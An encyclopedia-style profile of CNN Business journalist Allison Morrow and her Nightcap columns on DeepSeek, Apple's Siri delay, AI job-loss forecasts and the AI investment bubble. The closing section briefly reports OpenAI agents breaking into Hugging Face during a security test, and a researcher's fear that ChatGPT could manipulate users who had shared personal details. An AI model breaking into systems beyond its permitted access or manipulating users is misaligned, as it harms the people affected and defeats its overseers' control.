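# Allison Morrow: business journalist and author of CNN's Nightcap newsletter

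## Early career and the Nightcap newsletter, to 2022

Allison Morrow is a senior writer at CNN Business and the author of Nightcap, its evening newsletter. Since 2023, Morrow has regularly written there about artificial intelligence, including columns on Apple's AI features, predictions of mass job losses and whether investment in AI is a bubble.

Alison Morrow, whose first name has one "l", is a different journalist. She was an environmental reporter at KING TV, the NBC station in Seattle, according to the University of Washington's *Alison Morrow* (2020). Her career in local television was unconnected to CNN Business.

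### The Wall Street Journal

Someone named Allison Morrow worked at The Wall Street Journal from 2007 until at least 2016. This is probably the CNN writer, but that is an inference from the matching name and field. The biographies from the Journal years end before any move to CNN, and CNN's notices of Morrow's podcast appearances give a job title but no work history.

Morrow studied journalism and English at the University of Missouri and joined *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007 as a copy editor. Morrow then became a founding member of the paper's World Desk and its night editor. The fullest account of these early years is an October 2013 staff memo by Adam Horvath, then the Journal's world editor, announcing Morrow's return to New York from Hong Kong. *Morrow returning to WSJ's world desk* (Roush, 2013) reproduces the memo on a business journalism site.

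Morrow's Hong Kong posting began in 2010. Morrow worked with bureaus across Asia on each day's coverage for the website and social media, and eventually helped direct the paper's corporate coverage in the region and ran a column called Boss Talk Asia. Most of this work was editing, but Horvath also mentioned some reporting. Morrow covered the retrial of Nancy Kissel, the defendant in a Hong Kong case newspapers called the "milkshake murder", and co-wrote a feature on the city's dispute over judicial wigs. The wigs feature was an "a-hed", the Journal's name for a light but thoroughly reported story that traditionally runs on the front page.

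Back in New York, Morrow specialized in Asian news and became the World Desk's chief Asia news editor. Morrow's next job was as the Journal's "emerging-media editor", in charge of the team that made the paper's Snapchat edition, according to the program for the Online News Association's conference in September 2016. The biography in the program gives the same Twitter handle as the 2013 memo, so at least those two documents describe the same person.

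Snapchat, a messaging app with a young audience, let publishers post editions made for phones in its Discover section. The Wall Street Journal joined on January 6, 2016, as the nineteenth publisher on the American version, and was the first US newspaper and the first business publication there, according to Nieman Lab's *The Wall Street Journal is the first American newspaper to get a …* (2016). Five people produced the channel.

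The trade publication Digiday named Morrow as the leader of the Journal's Discover team. Most of the team worked in the United States, but Marshall, in London, could add three or four topical items before the edition went out at 7 a.m. New York time. On January 11 those items covered David Bowie's death, the Powerball lottery and the Golden Globes. CNN's Discover channel published at around 3 a.m., too early to include any of them. So Morrow was already running a short selection of the day's news, with a fixed deadline, for people who mostly weren't going to read the newspaper. Nightcap is similar, but goes out in the evening.

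### How Nightcap works

Nightcap was already running by June 2022, when CNN launched a video show to expand the "Nightcap franchise" beyond what it called a "popular newsletter" (CNN, 2022). The show started on June 16, with new episodes on Thursdays at 4 p.m. Eastern time and sponsorship from the investment firm Fidelity. Jon Sarlin of CNN Business hosted it and interviewed newsmakers and panels of guests about the week's business and technology stories. CNN wanted to reach younger viewers, whom it called "next-generation investors", and promised them a look at "where business meets culture". The announcement does not mention Morrow. Sarlin's show was separate from her newsletter, though the two shared a name and covered similar subjects.

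As of September 2023, Nightcap came out Monday to Thursday evenings. CNN's *Newsletters*, the network's sign-up page, advertised it with the line "We read all day so you don't have to." CNN Business had two other daily emails at the time. Before the Bell gave investors news and analysis before the market opened, and Markets Now gave a snapshot of prices and company news each weekday afternoon. Nightcap offered the day's top business stories to people who had been busy with other things, whether or not they owned shares.

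CNN often also runs the newsletter's lead item as an article on its website, frequently under the label "Analysis", which the network uses for pieces in which a staff journalist interprets the news and argues a point. Many people therefore find a Nightcap column through a search engine or a link, without subscribing to the newsletter. Some read it on another outlet's site, because CNN sells its journalism to other newsrooms through a service called CNN Newsource, which had more than 1,000 local and international partners in 2022 by the company's count.

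In AI coverage labeled as analysis, Morrow can say directly that a product is bad or that an executive's forecast is self-serving, whereas a straight news report would normally quote someone else saying so. Readers can check the facts in these pieces as they would any other reporting, but the judgments are Morrow's own and may look better or worse a year later.

### From FTX to ChatGPT

By December 2022 Morrow was a senior editor at CNN Business, according to *Inside the fall of a ‘crypto king’*, a CNN podcast episode with Morrow as the guest. The episode was about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell digital currencies. FTX's collapse in November had wiped out the personal fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Police had arrested him the week before the episode, and prosecutors had charged him with fraud. Morrow was there to explain how customers'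 money had allegedly been stolen and what the case might mean for the rest of the industry.

Morrow also discussed household finances, and continued to do so after AI arrived. In November 2025, by then a senior writer, she appeared on Audie Cornish's CNN podcast to discuss why the American economy felt worse than the official figures suggested. CNN's *Is the Economy OK?* (2025) lists signs of strain that the episode covered, including missed car payments, people crowdfunding their groceries, and rising prices for "everything from rent to hummus". In both episodes, Morrow's job was to explain why an official or corporate account differed from what ordinary customers were experiencing.

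FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. On November 30, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use online for free.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in existing writing, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it follow instructions. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one piece of text, adds it to what is already there and predicts again. It can write fluently on almost any topic, but what it writes can be false, because predicting likely text is a different task from checking whether a statement is true.

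A business column had several reasons to cover this technology. Companies pay people to draft, summarize and answer customers' questions, so a machine that could do even some of that work could affect wages and hiring. Building the models took expensive chips and data centers, and Microsoft, one of the largest companies on the stock market, had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. The people best placed to predict what the technology would do next were also very often selling it.

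## AI becomes a regular subject, 2023 to March 2025

Nightcap follows the day's business news, so AI was one of many subjects that could lead it. In the autumn of 2024 Morrow also wrote about the dockworkers' strike on the East Coast and a cryptocurrency inspired by Moo Deng, a baby pygmy hippo popular online. Local television stations that republish CNN's work listed both articles. Other CNN journalists were also writing critically about AI, and it is easy to mistake their work for Morrow's. For example, Samantha Murphy Kelly wrote "AI is not ready for primetime", from March 2024.

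Morrow saw the first two years after ChatGPT mainly as a story about who was paying for AI and why. This view is clearest in the opening of *DeepSeek just blew up the AI industry’s narrative*, a column from January 28, 2025. In a mock dialogue, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presents a toy that can write a book report. Venture capitalists announce that it will fix everything, and "doomers" that it will ruin everything. The technology companies ask for money, and later for electricity, while Wall Street asks where its return is. The chatbot itself gets one line. The line about restarting Three Mile Island refers to a real deal. In September 2024, the owner of a closed reactor at that Pennsylvania nuclear plant agreed to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft.

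### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model that performed about as well as the leading American ones. On Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's app store. Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17% that day. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any stock to that point. The Nasdaq index fell 3% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

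Morrow attributed the panic to a loss of faith in what American companies had been telling investors, that better AI required ever more computing power. That meant buying tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips and building giant data centers to hold them. If DeepSeek had made a ChatGPT competitor with far fewer chips, much of that spending might be unnecessary. Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith* (2025), published the same day, reached the same conclusion. It called the belief in scale a religion and cited Altman's claim that machine learning gets "predictably better with scale".

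As evidence, Morrow's column compared DeepSeek's base model with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. DeepSeek claimed to have built its model for less than $6 million, while Altman had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. DeepSeek also claimed to have used just 2,000 Nvidia chips, compared with 25,000 for GPT-4.

The first comparison is weaker than it looks. In its December 2024 technical report on the base model, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. That covers the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said in the NZ Herald, "Did DeepSeek really build an OpenAI for US$5m? Of course not". Morrow's sentence is accurate because she wrote "claims" and "base model", but readers probably took the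 figure as the price of the whole project.

The second comparison appears to contain a mistake. According to the column, OpenAI used Nvidia's H100 chips for GPT-4, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the H100 only went into full production that September. Later in the column, Morrow referred to "a handful of old processors", which understates 2,000 chips from the same generation as the H100.

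Morrow relied on Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, for the investment argument. Luria still thought it worthwhile for OpenAI to design better algorithms. But he said that after DeepSeek, building on the scale of Stargate, the half-trillion-dollar data center project announced at the White House the week before, was "ridiculous" and at the very least wasteful. Analysts at Wedbush, another investment firm, disagreed, and Morrow gave them the last word. They argued that a competitive consumer chatbot was a much smaller thing than the infrastructure for robots, self-driving vehicles and the rest of AI, which only Nvidia could supply.

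If an AI task needs a tenth of the computing power it used to, total demand for chips falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. In early 2025, demand for AI already appeared to be growing faster than efficiency. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 chip had jumped after DeepSeek released its base model in December, and that it kept rising after the release of R1.

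Nvidia's shares recovered from the 17% fall, which wiped out $600 billion and left the company worth about $2.9 trillion. On October 29, 2025, it became the first company to be worth $5 trillion, as Smith (2025) reported in *Nvidia is officially the world’s first $5 trillion company*. Anyone who read Morrow's headline as a forecast and sold Nvidia shares missed that rise. Her text was more careful than the headline. She wrote that the spending "may" turn out to be overblown and that one bad day on Wall Street isn't an apocalypse, and she quoted investors who thought the selloff was a tantrum. Luria's point was about whether Nvidia's customers will earn back what they spend, and a high share price doesn't settle that.

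### Apple's delayed Siri

Two months later, Morrow moved from the cost of AI to what ordinary people were getting from it. *Apple’s AI isn’t a letdown. AI is the letdown* ran on March 27, 2025, and several technology writers replied within days.

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. The main attraction was a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could search a person's own messages and email to answer questions. By March 2025 the company had postponed this Siri, saying only that it would arrive "in the coming year". Some smaller features were already out, including automatic summaries of text messages, which Morrow called "comically unhelpful". The technology press saw all this as a sign that Apple had fallen behind. Morrow thought that criticism was partly fair, but that the real problem was the underlying technology,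 which wasn't good enough for the kind of product Apple makes.

Morrow argued that Apple had announced it in a rush to please Wall Street. Investors wanted a "super cycle", an upgrade so attractive that huge numbers of people would replace their phones at once. Customers, in her account, hadn't asked for any of it.

The column's main evidence about customers was wrong. Morrow wrote that Apple pulled one of its early AI ads in 2024 because of a hostile reaction. Dan Moren, who otherwise admired the column, pointed out in Six Colors' *Is Apple really lagging in AI, or is AI lagging in usefulness?* that the ad, "Crush", was for the iPad. Apple released and withdrew it in May, a month before announcing Apple Intelligence. Google's Olympics ad for its Gemini chatbot would have been a better example. Google stopped showing it that August after viewers objected to a father using the chatbot to write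 his daughter's fan letter.

Without the ad, the column does little to show that customers were indifferent. Its remaining support is an observation by the journalist Casey Newton, whom Morrow quotes, that neither Google nor Amazon had found a use for AI that was making people rush out to buy a new phone or speaker. That is reasonable evidence about phones and speakers but much weaker evidence about AI in general, and Morrow's own column names ChatGPT and Claude as early commercial successes. OpenAI had said in February 2025 that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and the number has grown a great deal since, so people plainly wanted chatbots. But Morrow may well have been right that customers were indifferent to having one built into their phone's operating system and wouldn't pay for a new phone to get it.

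### The dispute with Kevin Roose

The column is also a reply to Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times who co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork with Newton. Roose had said on the podcast that Apple was "not meeting the moment in AI". Morrow quotes him as saying that a company building products on generative AI has to be more comfortable with mistakes and rough edges, and that many people who use these systems already know they are imperfect and learn to question them.

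Morrow's response was "Absolutely not." People have jobs, laundry and children, and Morrow saw no reason they should also have to study a language model's weaknesses before asking it something. Morrow compared this attitude to an old political joke that the party can never fail, it can only be failed. If every bad result is the fault of a timid company or an unskilled user, no result could count against the technology.

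Morrow's second argument was specific to Apple. People let their iPhones scan their faces and store their bank details because Apple has been strict about privacy and security for years. They also expect a new device to work when they switch it on, without a manual. Morrow thought unreliable features would lose Apple some of that trust for very little in return.

Roose's position is stronger than Morrow allowed. People got used to useful tools that make mistakes, such as web searches that return bad results and maps that occasionally send them down a closed road. A company that waits until its product never makes mistakes may never release it. But mistakes in those tools are fairly easy to see. A list of search results leaves the choice to the user, whereas an assistant that speaks one confident answer gives no hint that it might have picked the wrong email.

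Newton's view was closer to Morrow's than to Roose's, at least in the remarks Morrow quoted. On the same episode, Newton said AI was still mainly about science and research, and much less about products. Morrow agreed with both points, calling large language models "fascinating science" and an academic wonder with huge potential, but objecting to selling them as finished consumer products.

### The airport example

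Newton had also talked about a bot that is 80% accurate. Morrow argued that such a bot isn't a very useful product, and told readers that Newton had made up the figure.

The column uses an example from Apple's own presentation. Someone running late asks Siri when their mother's flight lands and at which New York airport. Siri finds the answer in their email and messages, so they don't have to look up the flight number and copy it into Google. Morrow wrote that this would be a fantastic time saver if it were 100% accurate and useless otherwise, because even a 2% error rate could send you to the wrong airport and leave your mother stranded.

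A rough calculation, not from the column, shows when that holds. If the assistant saves *s* minutes per use, gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and wastes *C* minutes with each wrong answer, using it saves time on average when *s* is greater than *pC*. If asking Siri saves 2 minutes and driving to the wrong airport wastes 90, the break-even error rate is 2/90, or about 2.2%.

| Situation | Chance of error | Average gain per use |
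|---|---|---|
| Wrong airport costs 90 minutes | 2% | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 minutes |
| Wrong airport costs 90 minutes | 20% | 2 − 18 = −16 minutes |
| Error costs only 5 minutes | 20% | 2 − 1 = 1 minute |
| User spends half a minute checking every answer | 20% | 2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 minutes |

"Useless" is only slightly too strong for an assistant that errs 2% of the time. Over a hundred questions, it would save 200 minutes and lose 180, and most people would rather do the lookup themselves than take that risk. At the 80% accuracy Newton imagines, the assistant would lose far more time on this job than it saved.

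The calculation somewhat understates the assistant's benefit, because a frazzled person reading their own email can also get the airport wrong. If they do so 1% of the time, an assistant with a 2% error rate adds only one percentage point of risk, and the average gain rises from 0.2 to 1.1 minutes.

The harm an error does matters at least as much as how often errors happen. A bad summary of a group chat about dinner wastes only a few seconds, since the messages are right there, so even a fairly sloppy summarizer could be worth having. Booking the wrong flight or sending a private message to the wrong person is more serious. Morrow's rule that anything under 100% is useless fits those tasks much better than it fits summarizing a chat.

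Checking the answer also changes the result. The last row of the table assumes that Siri shows the email it relied on, so the user can confirm the airport in half a minute and will notice every mistake. When the answer is wrong, they do the lookup by hand and lose only the 2 minutes they had hoped to save. With this check, an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time still saves time overall. But if the user has to open the mail app and search for the flight, checking takes as long as the original task and there is no point in asking Siri.

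Morrow and Roose disagreed mainly about whether users would check the system's answers. Roose was picturing users who know it is fallible and treat its answers with caution, while Morrow was picturing Apple's customers, whom the company has spent decades teaching that they don't need to check. Those customers would get in the car, so the full 90 minutes is the right measure of the time they would lose. Their trust makes Apple's products pleasant to use, but it also makes errors more harmful.

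### Replies to the column

Most of the writers who responded liked it. Moren called it an "astute take" and added that technology should adapt to people instead of the reverse. MacStories' *Approaching AI with a Critical Optimist's Eye* likened the scolding of users to Steve Jobs's suggestion in 2010 that people whose iPhone 4 lost its signal were holding it wrong. The blogger Ben Werdmuller, in a post that reused the column's title (2025), found such skepticism from a major outlet refreshing. Werdmuller granted that AI had some interesting uses, but had ethical and environmental worries about the companies selling it that went well beyond Morrow's complaint about accuracy.

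The most substantial objection came from Nick Heer, in Pixel Envy's *Apple’s Missteps in A.I. Are Partly the Fault of A.I*. Moren had read the column as suggesting that Apple might be well served by staying behind the cutting edge. Heer replied that Apple hadn't behaved like a company taking its time. It could have launched a few modest, reliable features and presented that as the responsible choice. Instead, it released modest, often unreliable features and promised much more. Heer reported that even the switch for turning Apple Intelligence off was broken, which is hard to blame on language models. Despite its title, disassociated's *Don’t blame Apple for the failure of Apple Intelligence, blame AI* (2025) raised a related doubt, expressing surprise that Apple had promised so much without understanding the technology better.

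Comparison with other phones also counts against Morrow's conclusion that "Apple is not the laggard in AI. AI is the laggard in AI." If language models were the whole problem, every company's AI features should have been about equally disappointing. But in TechRadar's *I believed in Apple Intelligence, but Apple let me down*, the reviewer, an iPhone owner, had AI switched off for two weeks without noticing, yet thought the AI on Google's cheaper Pixel 8a was excellent. That is one person's experience. Morrow's case was stronger on voice assistants. CNBC's report on the Siri delay, quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business, noted that all consumer voice assistants had trouble with wrong answers and with carrying out tasks. Amazon had announced an improved Alexa the month before and hadn't released it yet.

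Apple later gave an explanation that supports both Morrow and Heer. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said in June 2025 that the company had built a working version of the new Siri, but that the original design couldn't reach the quality customers expected, so Apple was moving to a second one. Reliability had therefore been the obstacle, as Morrow thought, and Apple had advertised the product before overcoming it. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models, which suggests that Apple was also behind its competitors, in addition to any shortcomings of AI in general.

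## Columns on job losses and the AI bubble, May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He made the forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which called the prospect a "white-collar bloodbath", and repeated it on CNN the next day.

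CNN (2025) published Morrow's reply on May 30. Morrow wrote that if a soda executive announced that soda-making was getting so good it would ruin the global economy, people would assume the executive was lying or had lost touch with reality. People listen when technology executives say similar things. The technology writer Doug Belshaw recommended the column as an example of following the money. Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs* summarized the column, but its headline omitted "entry-level", which made Amodei's forecast sound much bigger than it was.

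Morrow objected that Amodei had cited no evidence, that he had a product to sell, and that mass unemployment would leave businesses short of customers.

### Evidence and motive

Morrow was right that Amodei gave no research to support the 50% figure. Anthropic had been publishing data since February on the tasks people used Claude for, but the data didn't measure job losses. A number with no method behind it deserves little weight, but that doesn't make large job losses unlikely, and Morrow had no estimate of her own.

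Morrow had a low opinion of the technology. In her view, language models could summarize documents, "write dumb emails" and help children cheat on their homework, but they got basic facts wrong and hit their limits fast. She called them "quasi-reliable text predictors" and thought an economic revolution was very far off. This part of the column has aged worst, because AI has since done skilled white-collar work. By October 2026 it had found a serious bug that human programmers had missed in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, as Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in their AI business newsletter, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

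In the column, Morrow mostly questions Amodei's motives. Anthropic had released a major update to Claude days before the interview, and a company that sells labor-saving software benefits when employers believe the software can replace workers. She thought his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement) and wanted Anthropic to show the basis for them.

That is a good reason to check what Amodei says, but it doesn't show whether he is right. OpenAI sells a similar product, and its leaders have taken the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the two companies as split over whether AI would gut white-collar work or supercharge it. Either message can attract customers, so we can't use that motive to work out which company is wrong.

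Amodei answered the criticism on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He said that people could already verify some of Anthropic's warnings, that others depended on the future, and that the company would sometimes be wrong. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher with less to gain from such warnings, provided better evidence that they were sincere. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the statement, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that executives tended to sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

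Coxon was writing about extinction, not office jobs, and sincere people can make bad forecasts. But the soda comparison works only if the executive is exaggerating for effect, which now looks less likely than it did in May 2025.

### Who would buy anything?

In the *Axios* interview, Amodei also imagined a future with cancer cured, the economy growing 10% a year, the budget balanced and 20% of people out of work. Morrow asked how the economy could grow so fast if the unemployed couldn't afford to buy anything, and wrote that Amodei didn't say.

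In the same interview, he did suggest a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue to redistribute. That wouldn't raise enough to support 20% of the American labor force, or about 34 million people. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost $680 billion. To raise that from a 3% tax, AI companies would need revenue of almost $23 trillion, roughly three-quarters of the US economy today.

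Total spending can still grow while many households struggle, because the owners of companies spend and invest too. Something like this happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. The comparison is imperfect because workers kept their jobs in that case.

If Morrow is right about missing customers, job losses would also have worse consequences than Amodei described. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research built a popular doomsday scenario on that idea, in which layoffs reduce spending and cause a financial crisis. Her objection is therefore a good argument against 10% growth, but it isn't evidence that the jobs are safe.

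Morrow also asked the labor economist Aaron Sojourner whether high unemployment and fast growth could occur together. Sojourner said it would take a 30% jump in labor productivity, which he called "a wildly unprecedented vision". He said productivity had grown only 2% to 3% as computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s.

The 30% follows from arithmetic. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, the share of the labor force at work falls from 96% to 80%. If output also grows 10%, each remaining worker has to produce 1.10 × 96/80 = 1.32 times as much as before. But that assumes all the job losses happen in one year, while Amodei had allowed up to five. The table spreads them over five years, assuming that the labor force and working hours stay the same. This calculation isn't in the column.

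| Unemployment after five years | Economic growth | Productivity growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% a year | 3.3% a year |
| 20% | 2% a year | 5.8% a year |
| 20% | 10% a year | 14% a year |

The scenario is so extreme mostly because of the 10% growth, which wasn't part of the jobs forecast. For unemployment to reach the lower end of Amodei's range, productivity would have to grow only slightly faster than it did when offices were adopting computers. That hasn't happened yet, either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

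### What has happened to jobs

The forecast runs until May 2030, and so far the large job losses haven't come. The US unemployment rate was a little over 4% when Amodei spoke and 4.3% in January 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, explained to Lichtenberg (2026) why the losses hadn't come, in an article whose headline ended with the word "yet", *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

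US companies announced 108,435 layoffs in January 2026, up 118% from a year before. The payments company Block then said it would cut 40% of its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the decision to AI. Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* noted both, and also that Block's shares jumped 25% on the news. A jump like that gives executives a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Employers cited AI for only about 7% of January's layoffs, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm that compiles the figures.

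The investment firm Citadel Securities collected the opposing evidence in its reply to Citrini. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% in a year, and daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable" according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis, as Fortune (2026) reported that February. The rise in postings is less reassuring than it sounds because they had fallen a long way after 2022. Business leaders surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expected AI to reduce employment by around 0.7% over three years, while Amodei's forecast implies a loss roughly ten to twenty times as large.

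None of this directly concerns entry-level jobs, where Amodei expected the damage. A company that stops hiring graduates but keeps its existing staff announces no layoffs and barely affects the unemployment rate. The best evidence on these jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who studied records from ADP, a large payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic, including McCrory, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they did find signs of slower hiring of young people. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the decline. It has affected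 the group Amodei named, but it is far short of the half of entry-level jobs he warned could disappear.

Morrow quoted another objection from the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who pointed out that the United States once had more than two million secretaries and that new companies would create new jobs. Amodei addressed this kind of argument in an essay in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings, but the essay also contained much of the reasoning that had been missing in May 2025. Amodei argued that AI was improving faster than earlier technologies and could do so many kinds of mental work that people who lost one office job would struggle to find a similar one that was safe.

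Other chief executives thought companies would slow it down. Ravi Kumar of the consulting firm Cognizant thought AI could bring $4.5 trillion in productivity gains in the United States even if models never improved again, but only if companies reorganized their work and retrained their staff. Fortune (2026) contrasted his view with Amodei's after the World Economic Forum in Davos and noted that none of those steps was simple.

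By May, Amodei was open to a more hopeful possibility, the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises total demand for it. This appeared to happen with AI computing after DeepSeek, and cheaper legal or accounting work might similarly raise demand enough to keep people employed. Fortune (2026) doubted that this would help in time, and pointed out that a bigger market for legal services helps law firm partners but hurts junior associates whose document reviews a machine now does.

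Amodei said only that AI "could" do this and never gave a probability, so even a normal unemployment rate in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. That makes Morrow's complaint about unfalsifiable claims fairer than it first appears.

### The 17-times bubble

*Nightcap* ran another article on the money behind AI on October 18, 2025, this one about Julien Garran, an analyst at the British research firm MacroStrategy Partnership. Morrow almost certainly wrote it, since she is the newsletter's regular author. Garran had called AI part of the largest bubble in history, 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times that of the housing bubble that burst in 2008.

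The figure is based on an idea from Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who died in 1926. He thought that when borrowing is too cheap, money goes into projects that aren't worth funding. Garran's benchmark is that companies should pay about 2 percentage points more to borrow than the economy's growth rate before adjusting for inflation. If the economy grows 5%, they should pay 7%. If they can borrow at 4%, a project that returns 5% looks profitable, though it would lose money at 7%. Garran estimated how much capital had gone into such projects, as a share of the economy, and compared that with the share in the earlier bubbles.

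So the figure measures cheap money across the whole American economy. MarketWatch reported that October that the method covered housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles), as well as AI. The figure doesn't mean that AI stocks are 17 times as overpriced as internet stocks were, or that companies have wasted 17 times as much on data centers. Interest rates were very low for most of the decade before ChatGPT, so a good part of the excess is probably older than the AI boom. This distinction was missing from headlines such as *One Analyst Says AI Is the Biggest Bubble in History* (Harvey, 2025), which had the subtitle "17x Worse Than Dot-Com".

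The method also counts cheap borrowing as waste no matter how the borrower uses the money, but a data center built with a cheap loan may still earn a good return. It is a poor fit for AI because the largest technology companies paid for most of their early data centers from their own profits.

The calculation and the superlatives are Garran's, and Morrow's claims about AI investment in her DeepSeek column that January had been milder. But Garran shared much of Morrow's low opinion of what language models could do, and he thought every company developing them lost money.

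One argument against a bubble is that the companies doing most of the spending, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had large profits before AI and still do, while many dot-com companies had hardly any revenue. Fortune (2025) reviewed the warning signs in November and found steady cash flow and price-to-earnings ratios that were high but well below their dot-com peaks. Goldman Sachs hadn't found the wider economic distortions of the late 1990s either. Fortune called the AI spending a boom, at least for now, but found that financing data centers was becoming more complicated and somewhat riskier.

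### The accounts a year later

If Anthropic met its own expectations, Garran's claim about model developers was wrong about it by the middle of 2026. The company told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter and its first quarterly operating profit, according to AI to ROI (2026). A draft of its stock market filing, leaked in October, showed very large revenues but also possibly slowing growth and huge commitments to buy computing power, which will remain even if customers spend less than Anthropic expects.

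The claim was right about OpenAI. The company reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It was spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That might be sensible if sales kept tripling, but by the end of November revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and had hardly changed in two months, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it was still growing rapidly.

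Investors haven't lost interest in AI. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, the same week that Nvidia again beat expectations, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported. Both are weak evidence for or against a bubble. Since 1980, shares in newly listed American companies have risen by an average of nearly a fifth on their first day, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, and in 1999 the average was about 70%. Nvidia's profits are real, but they come from other companies' spending on AI and will last only as long as those companies think it is worthwhile.

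The argument from strong balance sheets has weakened since Fortune made it. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Bank of England, so they rely less on their own cash. In late November the Bank warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, so trouble at one quickly reaches the other. The Bank also thought some share prices still looked "stretched", even after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

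This warning is more useful than Garran's because it identifies who has borrowed and how losses could spread. It doesn't predict a crash, and none had happened by early December 2026. Whether AI is a bubble still depends on companies' future profits.

### Safety and the 2026 record

On February 11, 2026, CNN (2026) published *Nightcap*'s most direct article on AI safety, about researchers who issued public warnings as they left AI companies. It's probably by Morrow, though it reads more like a news report than the earlier columns. Zoë Hitzig had resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising, fearing that ChatGPT could manipulate people who had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that "the world is in peril".

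These people are harder to dismiss as salesmen than Amodei was. They usually give up a well-paid job when they leave, although former employees often keep shares, and both companies were preparing to sell stock to the public. *Nightcap* still made the old objection about executives, writing that they "have a financial incentive to hype up the power of their own products". Its example was Matt Shumer, head of the AI company HyperWrite, whose essay on AI replacing technology workers had just gone viral.

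The people in the article left for different or unclear reasons. Sharma didn't say why he was leaving, and Anthropic pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Two founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left without a clear explanation. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a mode allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and said the firing had nothing to do with issues she had raised. Hitzig's complaint is the clearest. It is about an existing business model and doesn't depend on superhuman AI.

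No later *Nightcap* columns on AI turned up, nor did anything by Morrow on particular AI laws or regulators. Later columns may well exist, since the newsletter comes out often. It is therefore unknown whether Morrow's low opinion of language models changed as they improved. The February article takes warnings about AI more seriously than the May 2025 column did, but it mostly reports what other people said.

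Much of the news that would test Morrow's position came later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and California sued OpenAI in November. In September AI leaders were asking governments and rivals to help slow the race, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Asking the government to limit a product would be an odd way to advertise it, although established companies sometimes welcome rules that burden new competitors.

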